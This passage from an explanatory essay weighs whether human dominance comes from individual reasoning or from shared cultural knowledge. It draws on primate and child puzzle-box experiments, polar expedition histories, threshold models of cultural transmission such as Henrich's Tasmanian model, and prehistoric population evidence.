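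After 30 hours with the box, one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage and four more had reached the second. Capuchin monkeys had 53 hours, and none reached the last stage. In another four groups of chimpanzees, the researchers trained one female to open all three stages, but her companions did little better. The children had two and a half hours, and 15 of 35 reached the last stage.

The children treated the box as a shared activity, telling each other what to do, copying one another and giving away 215 of the stickers they had won. All 15 who reached the last stage had received instruction or a gift, or had mostly copied what they saw. None of the 11 children without any such help got that far. Dean and colleagues concluded that cumulative culture needs a combination of teaching, imitation and generosity that chimpanzees and capuchins lack or barely have. The primatologist Victoria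 Horner disagreed. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, she said that chimpanzees have the right elements but take longer to invent and spread something new.

The experiment did not test children working alone. Reindl, Gwilliams and colleagues (2020) did so in *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning*, giving 35 children up to 20 minutes each with the same box. Nine reached the last stage without help. More children got past the first stage in groups (27 of 35) than alone (16 of 35), but in both studies 56 per cent of those who got past it went on to reach the last stage.

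This undermines much of the original conclusion. A child working alone for 20 minutes was far more likely to solve the box than a chimpanzee given companions and 30 hours, so the box seems to have measured a difference between individual minds. That difference may be partly cultural, because the children had presumably grown up with buttons, dials and sliding doors.

### Explorers who starved

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues argue that even adult humans are fairly helpless without inherited knowledge. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gives the example of Sir John Franklin's expedition, which left Britain in 1845 to find the Northwest Passage with two ships, a select crew, an extensive library and three years' food. Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in the Canadian Arctic. When food ran short, the men set out on foot, and all 129 members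 of the expedition died. Netsilik Inuit, whose name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat", had lived there for centuries using inherited knowledge of how to find food.

The sailors would have needed to know a great deal to live as the Netsilik did. The Netsilik made their best winter clothes from caribou skins taken in autumn, when the fur is the right thickness. They had no trees for firewood, so they heated their snow houses by burning seal fat in stone lamps. To catch a seal, a hunter had to find its breathing hole under the snow, work out the shape of the chamber below and wait in the dark, sometimes for hours, until a bit of down over the hole moved. Franklin's men were presumably as intelligent as the Netsilik and had about two years to figure all this out, but they did not. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903, learned from the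 Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived.

Henrich and Richard McElreath tell a similar story in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003), about Robert Burke's attempt to cross Australia in 1860. Burke and his companion William Wills ended up living on nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people ate. They didn't prepare it properly, so it slowly poisoned them, and both died even though they had plenty of it to eat.

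These stories have weaknesses as evidence. Scurvy and perhaps lead poisoning had weakened Franklin's men. There were also over a hundred of them, compared with seven in Amundsen's party, in a place that Boyd and colleagues call unproductive even by Arctic standards. And expeditions that ended in disaster are more famous than those that coped.

The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are a better case because they already knew how to live in the Arctic. In the 1820s, an epidemic apparently killed many of their older, more knowledgeable people. The survivors had no kayaks, bows or fishing spears for about 40 years. They remembered these tools and badly needed them, but couldn't recreate them. When Inuit from Baffin Island arrived around 1862 and reintroduced them, the Polar Inuit adopted them at once.

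Boyd and colleagues add that people often don't understand why their own customs work. In Fiji, taboos stop pregnant women from eating the fish most likely to poison them, but the women give quite different reasons for the rules. When an adult shows how to open a box and includes pointless steps, children copy those steps, whereas chimpanzees mostly skip them. Copying everything is safer for someone who can't tell which steps matter, such as a person making Arctic clothing for the first time.

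### The case for individual reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker gives individual reasoning a much larger role. *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) develops John Tooby and Irven DeVore's idea that humans survive by working out cause and effect. Most animals and plants rely on defences such as speed, armour or poison, which take many generations to improve. People can devise a trap or a way of removing a poison within a lifetime, so the animals and plants they eat cannot evolve new defences fast enough.

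Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt by the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, smoked it with burning termite nest and sealed the other exits. They dug several holes but missed the animal, so one man knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others listened for the knot and dug where they heard it. Pinker says that the hunters had inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest. An account of one hunt can't show how much was new, since the man with the vine may have seen somebody do the same thing before.

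Experiments with stone tools give a more direct comparison of adults on an unfamiliar problem. The beginners in Snyder and colleagues' study reinvented early knapping without a teacher. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn how to make and use sharp stone tools* (2023) reports a similar test of four chimpanzees, who made no sharp flakes in six hours on their own and still failed after humans showed them how. The human adults had invented a technique that these chimpanzees couldn't copy. But four animals is a very small sample, the people already knew what a knife was, and a bonobo raised by humans has learned to make simple stone tools.

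Researchers have also tested whether people need to understand a technology to improve it. In a 2019 experiment by Maxime Derex and colleagues, people took turns adjusting weights on a wheel to make it roll down a track faster, and each person saw some of the previous person's results. The wheels became faster along each chain of five people, but the people at the end understood the physics no better than those at the beginning. François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment in 2021 and found that understanding did improve along with the wheel. Copying and tinkering may therefore sometimes be enough, but these results don't rule out a role for reasoning.

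Boyd and colleagues' own example of gradual invention involves plenty of reasoning. Hunters in West Greenland could not shoot from kayaks because the boats swerved before they could aim. In 1824, a hunter named Jens Reimer tried trailing a line behind his kayak, then fastened a wooden plate to the stern like a ship's rudder. Younger men made crude copies and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they happened to work better. Luck and copying mattered a great deal, but the process began with a man who understood his problem and tested more than one solution.

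### What animals learn from one another

If human power comes from shared knowledge, we need to know why other animals haven't built up their own. One influential answer was that apes only pick up behaviour they could have invented individually, which *Do as I do* (University of St Andrews, 2024) calls the "zone of latent solutions" hypothesis. Two experiments published in March 2024 challenge the idea that only humans can learn from others what they couldn't invent themselves.

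van Leeuwen, Detroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, gave two groups, 66 chimpanzees in all, a box that released food if they held open a drawer and put a ball in it. None worked this out in three months. The researchers then trained one female in each group, and 14 others learned to operate the box. According to Scientific American, the two females opened it at least 1,000 times each, and each learner had watched at least nine times.

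Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found something similar in an animal with a tiny brain. To reach sugar solution in a box, a bee had to push aside a blue tab and then a red one, with no reward for the first step. In three colonies without a trained bee, no bee opened the box in 12 to 24 days. Even the bees being trained ignored the blue tab until the researchers put a temporary reward under it. But five of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a trained one.

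The bees may not have needed to understand or imitate much. Each of the five learners had a partner that squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and bees sometimes followed closely behind a partner as it opened the box. Vivek Nityananda's commentary, *Social learning and culture in bees* (2024), is aptly subtitled "Simple mechanisms, complex outcomes".

Both experiments show that animals can learn a behaviour they failed to invent, but not that they can accumulate knowledge, because humans invented the solutions and trained the first animals to use them. Most of the untrained chimpanzees and bees also failed to learn the solutions. The primatologist Frans de Waal hoped that the chimpanzee result would end a decades-long debate, but van Leeuwen told Utrecht University that "it is only one study" (*Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate themselves*).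 Van Leeuwen suspects that other factors mainly explain the difference between human and chimpanzee culture.

In a study published in *Science* in November 2024, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues looked for cumulative culture in wild chimpanzees by comparing feeding techniques at 35 African sites with genetic evidence of migration between populations. Populations linked by migration were especially likely to share techniques that use several tools in sequence, such as digging down to a termite nest with a stout stick and then fishing with a thinner one. The link was weaker for simpler techniques. This suggests that migrants carried skills from group to group, and that the complex toolkits developed from simpler ones. Related populations may also resemble each other because of their genes or habitats, but it isn't obvious why that would affect complex techniques most.

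Chimpanzees may accumulate so little culture partly because they are reluctant to switch to better techniques. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* describes an experiment in which chimpanzees that had learned one solution kept using it after watching three others use a different one, even when the alternative gave a better reward. Children switched. If everyone behaves as the chimpanzees did, progress stops as soon as a group has a solution that works. The article suggests that teaching solved this problem in the human lineage, since a keen teacher puts pressure on others to change. On this view, much of what sets humans apart is motivation rather than intelligence.

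### Cumulative or open-ended?

Whether other animals have cumulative culture depends on the definition. Some researchers require only that a behaviour improves as it passes from one individual to another. Japanese macaques may meet this standard. In 1953, a young female called Imo began rinsing sand off sweet potatoes in a stream, and within a decade macaques were dipping them in the sea between bites, possibly for the taste. A stricter definition requires a result that no individual could have reached alone, such as the computer. Dipping potatoes in the sea may not qualify, because a single macaque could probably have thought of it.

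In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Feldman conclude that neither accumulation nor accurate copying is unique to human culture, so neither is likely to explain human dominance. They compare human culture with animal traditions and with epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on chemical changes that affect how genes work. *What makes human culture unique?* (ASU News, 2024) gives the example of humpback whale songs, which spread between groups and become more complex over time.

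Morgan and Feldman propose that human culture differs from animal culture because it is open-ended. The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* explains that animal cultures affect a few activities, such as feeding and courtship. Human cultures keep expanding into new ones, from clothing to storytelling. A whale song can become more elaborate but remains a song, whereas people can use a basket-making technique to make fish traps, and then trade the fish.

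This distinction is useful, but it describes how humans differ without explaining why. Morgan has suggested that other animals may struggle to imagine long sequences of actions or goals within goals. If that is right, human culture is open-ended because of an ability in individual minds, one that looks rather like the nesting of phrases that Berwick and Chomsky attribute to Merge.

It is also hard to say when culture became open-ended. The long plateau in handaxe-making suggests that culture had reached a limit, unless hominins were still making progress with wood and fibre. If the limit was real, human culture may have been cumulative long before it was open-ended, and only the shift to open-ended culture would explain why humans became so powerful.

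### How far the explanations compete

Franklin's men had human minds but lacked the local knowledge they needed, and a human mind achieves little without inherited knowledge. An ape, however, can take in very little of that knowledge even when surrounded by it. In 1931, the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in an infant chimpanzee called Gua and raised her alongside their baby son. She learned some practical skills before he did, including eating with a spoon, but she never learned to talk, and the experiment ended after nine months.

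Both sides accept much of this. Boyd and colleagues think that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but that this isn't enough to explain human success. In *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, Richerson and Boyd (2020) describe the ape ancestor of humans as already "highly intelligent". Pinker thinks that know-how, language and cooperation evolved together because each made the others more valuable. Knowing how to catch an armadillo is worth more to someone who can explain it to a friend and get a favour in return.

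The dispute is easier to settle if we separate two comparisons. The puzzle box and knapping experiments suggest that human and chimpanzee minds differ, and this must be part of why only humans built up so much knowledge. But people today and people 100,000 years ago probably had much the same minds, so nearly all the difference in their power must come from knowledge and from the larger, better organised populations it made possible. The moon landings mostly illustrate this second difference, although writers on AI usually cite them when comparing humans with chimpanzees.

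Shared knowledge may also have changed the minds that used it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* argues that most of the supposedly unique human social skills exist to some degree in other species, and that they became stronger in humans because our ancestors depended on culture. If so, part of the mental difference between humans and apes is a result of culture rather than its original cause. Shared knowledge may not always have made individuals cleverer, however. Hahn, Sergiou and colleagues (2025), in *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, point out that living in a group creates new problems but can also reduce the need for thinking, since others may already have the answer.

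The threshold argument can hold on either account, but it needs different evidence for each. If the human advantage comes mainly from individual reasoning, a modestly better mind should gain a lot of power even when it has to find things out for itself, and Franklin's expedition is one example that suggests otherwise. If the advantage comes mainly from shared knowledge, a modest improvement in minds could still have had enormous effects, as long as it let people pass on more knowledge than they lost.

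## Can a small change in learning or group size start cumulative culture?

Several mathematical models describe what happens when a group starts to pass on slightly more than it loses. Each model's assumptions imply a threshold for some input, such as how accurately people copy or how many people learn from one another. Whether human ancestors crossed such a threshold depends on whether those assumptions hold, and on inputs that researchers have mostly not measured.

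### How long a skill survives

Suppose one person in each generation knows a skill and has one learner, who copies it successfully with probability *p*. The skill then lasts for 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average, counting the inventor's own. It lasts 10 generations if *p* is 0.90, 20 if it is 0.95 and 100 if it is 0.99. A small gain in transmission fidelity, the accuracy of copying, can double how long a skill lasts.

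This formula has no threshold, because the average lifetime rises steeply but smoothly. A threshold appears if each skilled person can have several learners. If each has two, a skilled person produces 2*p* new ones on average. The skill will die out if *p* is below 0.5 and can spread if *p* is above it, much like the neutrons in Fermi's pile.

However, skills differ in how hard they are to copy. If a tool takes ten techniques and a learner has a 95 per cent chance of picking up each, the chance of learning all ten is only 60 per cent. The tool would last about 2.5 generations, compared with 20 for a single technique. As copying improves, groups should be able to keep simple skills reliably first and harder ones later, so the number of skills a group can keep may grow gradually even if each has its own sharp threshold. This growth may be less gradual if some skills depend on others. People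 who can't make string can't make nets, so reliably keeping one basic skill may make many others possible.

### Gains against losses

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated groups whose skills build on one another. Each group starts with two of ten basic skills. At every step it does one of four things: invents another basic skill, combines two skills it already has, modifies one, or loses one. Useful skills are less likely to be lost than useless ones. Lewis and Laland ran the simulation for 5,000 steps with probabilities of loss from 0.2 to 0.7. They used loss as a stand-in for copying fidelity, because poorly copied skills vanish sooner.

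Cumulative culture developed only when the probability of loss was 0.5 or lower, and it increased sharply when that probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4. Loss explained 75 per cent of the variation in how rich and complex the cultures became. Taken separately, combination explained 30 per cent and modification 10 per cent, while invention from scratch had no significant effect.

The threshold at 0.5 follows almost directly from the set-up, because each step adds or removes one skill and gains and losses cancel out at that value. At 0.4, a group can gain up to a net 1,000 skills over 5,000 steps. The jump looks dramatic partly because a modest surplus builds up over so many steps.

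A loss rate of 0.4 isn't always low enough for skills to keep accumulating, either. When invention from scratch was as common as combination and modification put together, the number of skills levelled off, presumably because there were only ten basic skills to invent. When groups mostly combined and modified existing skills, the number grew exponentially at the same loss rate. Keeping skills may be necessary for cumulative culture, but people also have to combine and modify them.

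### Henrich's critical population

*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) showed how group size could affect cumulative culture. In Henrich's model, *N* people learn a skill, such as making fishing nets, and each tries to copy the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most do worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment. The most common shortfall is α, and β measures how widely the results vary. Henrich assumes the results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of unusually good results.

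The rest follows from two properties of that curve:

- The average result is 0.577β better than the most common one.
- The best of *N* results is, on average, β × ln *N* better than the average one.

The best net-maker is therefore β × ln *N* better than the average person of the same generation. The next generation copies the best net-maker but ends up, on average, α − 0.577β worse. Subtracting the loss from the gain gives the change in average skill per generation:

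Change in skill = −α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

Skill grows only if this is positive, which requires a population larger than *N*\* = *e*^(α/β − 0.577). The ratio α/β measures how hard the skill is to learn:

| α/β | Critical population *N*\* |
|---|---|
| 7 | 616 |
| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

A group of 1,000 learners would get better at a skill with a ratio of 7 and gradually lose one with a ratio of 8. Lowering the ratio by 1 cuts the critical population by almost two-thirds, so a small improvement in learning has the same effect as a large increase in population.

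In Henrich's model, copying errors can help a skill improve. A larger β lowers the critical population because more varied results include more lucky improvements. If everyone copied perfectly, α and β would both be zero and nobody would ever improve on the best net-maker.

Doubling the population adds 0.69β per generation, however large the group already is. Population size matters much more in other models. In *Greater than the sum of its parts?*, migrants bring together skills from separate populations, and small changes in population size have disproportionate effects on the number of skills.

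### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built his model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut them off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, Aboriginal Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the mainland, 200 kilometres to the north, had almost all of these tools and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

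Tasmanians may never have had some of these tools, but they were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago. At a site called Rocky Cape, archaeologists found three stone tools for every bone tool among those from 7,000 years ago, and 15 for every bone tool among those from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were no bone tools.

Henrich began with an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. He excluded children and older people, assumed that men and women learned different skills, and got about 800 learners for any one skill. With that many learners, people should improve at skills with an α/β ratio below about 7.3 and get worse at harder ones. This matches his reading of the archaeological record, in which stone tools became slightly finer while harder technologies disappeared.

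Some archaeologists think the Tasmanians gave up tools that weren't worth the trouble in their climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, lived in a similar but colder place and used bows, seal nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they kept in contact with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute how much the Tasmanians lost. They say that bone points are the only artefact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians kept making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were all harder to make. If so, they lost an easy skill and kept harder ones, which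 is the opposite of what the model predicts.

The two sides don't even agree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich calls crude rafts. Henrich also acknowledged doubts about whether Tasmanians had ever fished, since the fish bones at one site might have come from seals' stomachs. With so much in dispute, Tasmania is weak evidence for a critical population size.

### Does group size matter elsewhere?

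Vaesen and colleagues also object to the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents. If people learn only from their parents, or copy whatever is most common, the link between population size and skill disappears.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied later that year that people do both, learning first from their parents and then from anyone who is clearly better. Aka foragers in central Africa, for example, learn from great hunters. Henrich had already shown in 2004 that if only some people copy the best person, skill changes more slowly but the critical population stays the same.

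That result is a little generous, because his formula implies that children lose nothing, on average, when they learn from their parents. But the model still works without this assumption. If half of all learners copied the best person and the other half lost just as much skill copying their parents, the critical population would roughly double, because half as many people would have a chance of surpassing the best person.

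The evidence from real societies is less favourable to Henrich. Vaesen and colleagues count eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation for complex tools. Two found the predicted link. Of the other six, four found a link only with environmental risk, such as the danger that food will run out.

Whether larger populations have more complex tools seems to depend on how people get their food. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that they did in a sample of 40 farming and herding groups, and that their tools were also more varied. But larger societies also have more specialists, who might make more complicated tools because they get more practice. For hunter-gatherers, *Expanding the causal menu* reports that several surveys found risk to be a better predictor of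 toolkits than population density. This is a problem for a theory of human origins, since all our ancestors were hunter-gatherers until about 10,000 years ago.

Henrich and colleagues object that these studies counted the wrong people, because the model concerns everyone who shares information. A band of 50 with many visitors may belong to a network of thousands. They are right that a census can't measure the size of that network, but until somebody measures it, supporters of the model can explain away almost any negative result.

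Experiments avoid this problem because researchers decide who can learn from whom. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which chains of people made things such as paper airplanes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to accumulate when people could teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. These results support the direction of the effects, but the groups were too small and the experiments too short to show whether a threshold lies at 600 people or 6,000.

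The effect of group size also depends on how complexity is defined. *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture* (Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes, 2014) defines a complex skill as one whose parts affect one another. Changing your grip on a hammerstone, for example, might spoil a strike that worked before. The paper compares populations of 10 and 500 over 100 generations. The larger population did better at simple skills but lost its consistent advantage as the parts became more interdependent. Copying errors then did more damage, and good performers stood out less, so learners had trouble choosing whom to copy.

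### An ability that doesn't pay when it is rare

Henrich's model starts with people who can already learn complicated skills from one another. Boyd and Richerson (1996), in *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare*, asked why so few species evolved that ability.

Many animals learn socially in a more limited way. A young monkey that follows its mother to a feeding place may work out for itself what to eat there. This can keep a habit going for generations, but one clever individual's improvement does not spread because each monkey has to work out the behaviour alone. For improvements to accumulate, learners must be able to pick up the improved behaviour by watching others. Boyd and Richerson assume that this takes special mental equipment, which also has a disadvantage.

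In one of their models, an individual has a probability δ of working out a useful skill alone, and the skill brings a benefit *D*. An individual with the new ability can also watch *n* others and copy any who have the skill. Suppose the environment never changes and both ways of learning cost the same. While the ability is rare, its benefit is:

[1 − (1 − δ)^*n*] × (1 − δ) × *D*

The expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the *n* others has the skill. The factor (1 − δ) is the chance that the observer would not have worked it out anyway. With ten others to watch, the formula gives:

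| Chance of inventing the skill alone (δ) | Benefit of copying while the ability is rare |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 10 per cent of *D* |
| 20 per cent | 71 per cent of *D* |
| 1 per cent | 9 per cent of *D* |
| 0.01 per cent | 0.1 per cent of *D* |

The ability to learn by observation is most useful for moderately difficult skills. Cumulative culture is made up of skills that hardly anyone could invent, and for these the ability is almost useless at first, because the first good observers have nobody to copy. Once most of the group can learn by observation, they can preserve a rare invention, and the benefit approaches the whole of *D*.

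This creates a threshold in how common the ability is. A species could stay below that threshold for millions of years, even if cumulative culture would eventually make the species far more successful. Boyd and Richerson point out that capuchins are very clever and live in groups, but had shown no good evidence of learning by observation. They suggest that the ability could have begun in our ancestors as a by-product of another trait, such as walking upright or communicating with complex sounds.

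Later experiments weaken the claim that the ability is rare, since some chimpanzees and even bumblebees have learned from others what they had failed to invent. But accurate copying may still be rare. *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) describes a model in which accurate copying evolves when animals often learn alone and lose little by it. Less accurate copying evolves when they seldom learn alone and lose a lot by it. It is also more robust when the skills are simple. The conditions for accurate copying may be harder to meet, which could explain why many animals learn socially but very few build up much culture.

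### Brains and culture together

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated how brains, social learning and group size might evolve together. (Henrich is a co-author, so this isn't independent support for his earlier model.) Most of their simulations start with 50 groups of ten individuals who all learn alone. A larger brain can hold more knowledge, but it also raises the risk of dying before reproducing. For an empty brain, that risk rises with the square of its size, from 25 per cent at size 50 to 100 per cent at size 100. Knowledge lowers the risk, and groups with more knowledge can support more members.

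Each simulation lasted 200,000 generations, roughly the time since our split from chimpanzees. In some, a feedback loop developed. Individuals evolved larger brains and worked out more for themselves, which gave others something worth copying. Selection then favoured social learning, a longer childhood and more skill at choosing whom to copy. Knowledge accumulated and supported larger brains and groups, which could hold more knowledge. This suggests a way around Boyd and Richerson's problem, because clever individual learners supply the first knowledge.

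The loop took off only under narrow conditions. Knowledge had to improve survival considerably. Reproduction couldn't be limited to a few of the most knowledgeable individuals, because that left too little variety for others to learn from. Learners also had to acquire, on average, more than about 85 per cent of what the individual they learned from knew, and close to 100 per cent if the population began with no social learners. A species that already depends on culture may therefore be able to maintain it with less accurate learning than it needed at the start.

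The simulations match some patterns in living primates, such as the tendency of species with larger brains to live in larger groups. This is only modest support, because researchers already knew of those patterns and have other explanations for them.

### Which numbers has anyone measured?

Hardly any of the critical values in these models come from measurements.

| Model | Input | Source of the value |
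|---|---|---|
| Single chain of copying | Chance of success, *p* | Assumed |
| Lewis and Laland | Chance of losing a skill | Range tried, 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Henrich | Shortfall α and variation β | Assumed |
| Henrich | Learners in Tasmania, *N* | Rough estimate from historical population |
| Boyd and Richerson | Chance of inventing a skill, benefits and costs | Assumed |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues | Share of knowledge copied | Range tried, 75 to 100 per cent |
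| Muthukrishna and colleagues | Effect of knowledge on survival | Range tried |
| Muthukrishna and colleagues | Length of the simulation | Date of the split from chimpanzees |

Lewis and Laland noted in 2012 that there were no data on typical transmission fidelity in different species, or on how it differs between teaching, imitation and other kinds of learning. Henrich hoped that experiments with traditional tools would eventually provide values for α and β. The models also define fidelity differently. An 85 per cent share of someone's knowledge differs from an 85 per cent chance of copying one skill, so a threshold from one model can't be applied to another.

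A small change could have been enough only if our ancestors were already close to the threshold, and nobody knows how close they were. The difference between living species looks large. Herrmann and colleagues tested only one kind of copying, but children did far better than chimpanzees, so the results don't suggest that chimpanzees copy almost as faithfully as humans.

### Crossing a threshold slowly

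A group can cross a threshold without any sudden change. Suppose each innovation leads to an average of *R* further innovations in the next generation. *R* works like *k* in the fission example, so if it is above 1, the total number of innovations can grow without limit. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit argues that *R* rose above 1 in human culture.

Yet at *R* = 1.01, the number of new innovations per generation doubles only every 70 generations, or about 1,740 years. Over three generations, it would rise by 3 per cent at *R* = 1.01 and fall by 3 per cent at *R* = 0.99, so nobody alive at the time could tell whether *R* was above or below 1. At *R* = 1.1, it would double in about 180 years, so the speed of growth depends on how far *R* rises above 1.

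Henrich's equation behaves the same way. With 800 learners, reducing α/β from 7.3 to 7.2 makes average skill rise instead of fall, but only by 0.06β per generation. At that rate, it would take about 16 generations, or 400 years, to improve by one β.

Even an *R* of 1.01 implies growth too fast for most of prehistory. If it had lasted for 100,000 years, the number of innovations per generation would have grown by a factor of more than a hundred quadrillion. The archaeological record shows nothing like that, so if our ancestors crossed such a threshold early on, *R* must have stayed extremely close to 1 or repeatedly fallen back below it.

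## When did humans become powerful, and how fast?

If human knowledge ever grew as quickly as these models allow, the effect should be visible in the size of the population. Until about two centuries ago, finding ways to get more food mostly led to more people. The economist Brad DeLong writes in *WEEK 2* (2026), a page for his economic history course, that our ancestors became shorter, sicker and more unequal when they took up farming, even as their numbers grew. Population is therefore a fair measure of a species' power before industry, but a poor measure of how well anyone lived. It is an even poorer measure of ability, because a population can grow a thousandfold without anyone becoming cleverer.

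### How many people were there?

Researchers estimate prehistoric population sizes mainly from the population densities of recent hunter-gatherers or from the genetic diversity of living people. Both methods leave a lot of room for error. Zhu and colleagues (2021) compared records of hunter-gatherers from 357 locations and found that the number of people for a given amount of plant growth varied a thousandfold. Older estimates of the world's population just before farming range from 1 million to 20 million. The simulation by Zhu and colleagues of people hunting and gathering gives 17 million, but they fitted it to groups from the last two centuries, who presumably had better technology than ancient foragers.

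A common figure for the world population 10,000 years ago is 6 million, which BioNumbers' *Human Population Size at onset of Neolithic 10000 years before present* traces to a 1984 paper by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Yet *Stochastic models support rapid peopling of Late Pleistocene Sahul* puts the maximum at 6.3 to 6.5 million for Sahul alone, the ice-age landmass that joined Australia to New Guinea. For Europe, *Changes in limiting factors for forager population dynamics in Europe* estimates about 117,500 people 21,000 years ago (range 28,300 to 625,000) and 213,900 people 8,000 years ago (range 52,000 to 1.1 million). Nearly all of the first range falls within the second.

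Growth was probably not steady either. *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication* cites a whole-genome study by Heng Li and Richard Durbin, which estimated that the human population peaked between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago, shrank, and began to recover only 50,000 to 30,000 years ago. Genetic methods can, however, mistake the splitting of one population into several for a change in its size. Archaeology tends to miss such swings. In *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers so different?*, Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2020) point out that growth rates from archaeological data are orders of magnitude lower than those of hunter-gatherers observed directly, and attribute the gap to the coarseness of the record. A group growing by 1 per cent a year doubles in 70 years, so it could boom and crash within a few centuries and leave little trace.

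### Early signs of unusual power

Where people lived is easier to establish than how many there were. In *Becoming Human*, the archaeologist Colin Renfrew (2006) dates the main spread of *H. sapiens* out of Africa to 50,000 to 60,000 years ago. People had reached Indonesia and Australia by about 45,000 years ago, and the Americas and the Pacific islands later. *H. erectus* had also spread widely, leaving Africa more than a million years earlier. But *H. sapiens* crossed open sea to reach Australia and later settled the Arctic, and no earlier hominin is known to have done either on this scale.

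The other hominins disappeared during this expansion, including the Neanderthals about 40,000 years ago. A small advantage could have been enough to cause this. If the *H. sapiens* population grew 2 per cent more per generation than the Neanderthal population, the ratio between them would shift about fiftyfold in 200 generations, or 5,000 years. *On the ecological impact of prehistoric hunter-gatherers in Europe* (2025) uses a computer model to compare the vegetation burned by Neanderthals in an earlier warm period with that burned by *H. sapiens* foragers after the last ice age. Both groups affected areas of broadly similar size around their camps, so by this measure the *H. sapiens* foragers were not much more powerful than the Neanderthals.

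The loss of large animals is stronger evidence. Australia lost its giant marsupials after people arrived, and the Americas lost their mammoths and ground sloths. Researchers have long argued over whether hunting or climate caused these extinctions, and in the Americas the two are hard to separate because people spread as the ice age was ending. Kumagai (2024) lists five studies, published between 2014 and 2023, that point to people as the main cause. If they are right, foragers with stone-tipped weapons changed continents tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed.

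### The sapient paradox

Anatomically modern people lived for well over 100,000 years without farms, cities or writing. Renfrew called this the "sapient paradox". In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (2013), he asks why rapid cultural change began only 10,000 years ago if the genetic basis of humankind was in place 200,000 years ago. He calls this period of rapid change the "tectonic phase". In an earlier lecture, he dated its start to 60,000 years ago, with the spread out of Africa, which makes the delay a good deal shorter.

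The paradox holds only if human minds hardly changed in the meantime. *The emergence of genetic variants linked to brain and cognitive traits* (2025) complicates this by dating many such variants to between 300,000 and 2,000 years ago. But a variant's appearance doesn't show that it spread to everyone or made anyone more capable. Renfrew's argument that minds changed little seems stronger. Like Miyagawa and colleagues, he reasons from what separated populations still share, and infers that a child born 60,000 years ago had much the same innate capacities as one born today.

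Climate is the best explanation for the timing of farming. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, argue that farming was impossible in the last ice age because the air was low in carbon dioxide, much of the land was dry, and the weather was too erratic to rely on crops. Sea temperatures off California, for example, fluctuated by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C since then. The climate became much more stable around 11,600 years ago. Farming then arose independently in about a dozen places, according to *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis* (2025). Populations so far apart are unlikely to have all started within several thousand years of one another without a common cause. Richerson and colleagues also think farming was compulsory in the long run, because groups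 that farmed outnumbered their neighbours and put pressure on them to follow.

One objection is that *H. sapiens* also lived through a warm period between 129,000 and 116,000 years ago, and nobody farmed then. One reply is that 13,000 years may not have been long enough for farming to develop. Most people in western North America were still foraging when Europeans arrived, after more than 11,000 years of stable climate in a region that resembles the Near East in many ways. It is also unclear how stable the earlier warm period was, because ice movement may have distorted that part of the Greenland record.

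Another explanation is that there were too few people for crowding to force foragers to put more work into getting food from plants. Genetic estimates in *An earlier revolution* suggest that the ancestors of farming peoples began to outnumber those of today's hunter-gatherers about 20,000 years ago, well before farming. Richerson and colleagues doubt that crowding determined the pace of change. They argue that foragers can fill the available land quickly, so they would have been under pressure nearly all the time, and the slow step must have been inventing better ways to get food. A larger population could still have helped by supplying more inventors and learners, as in Henrich's model.

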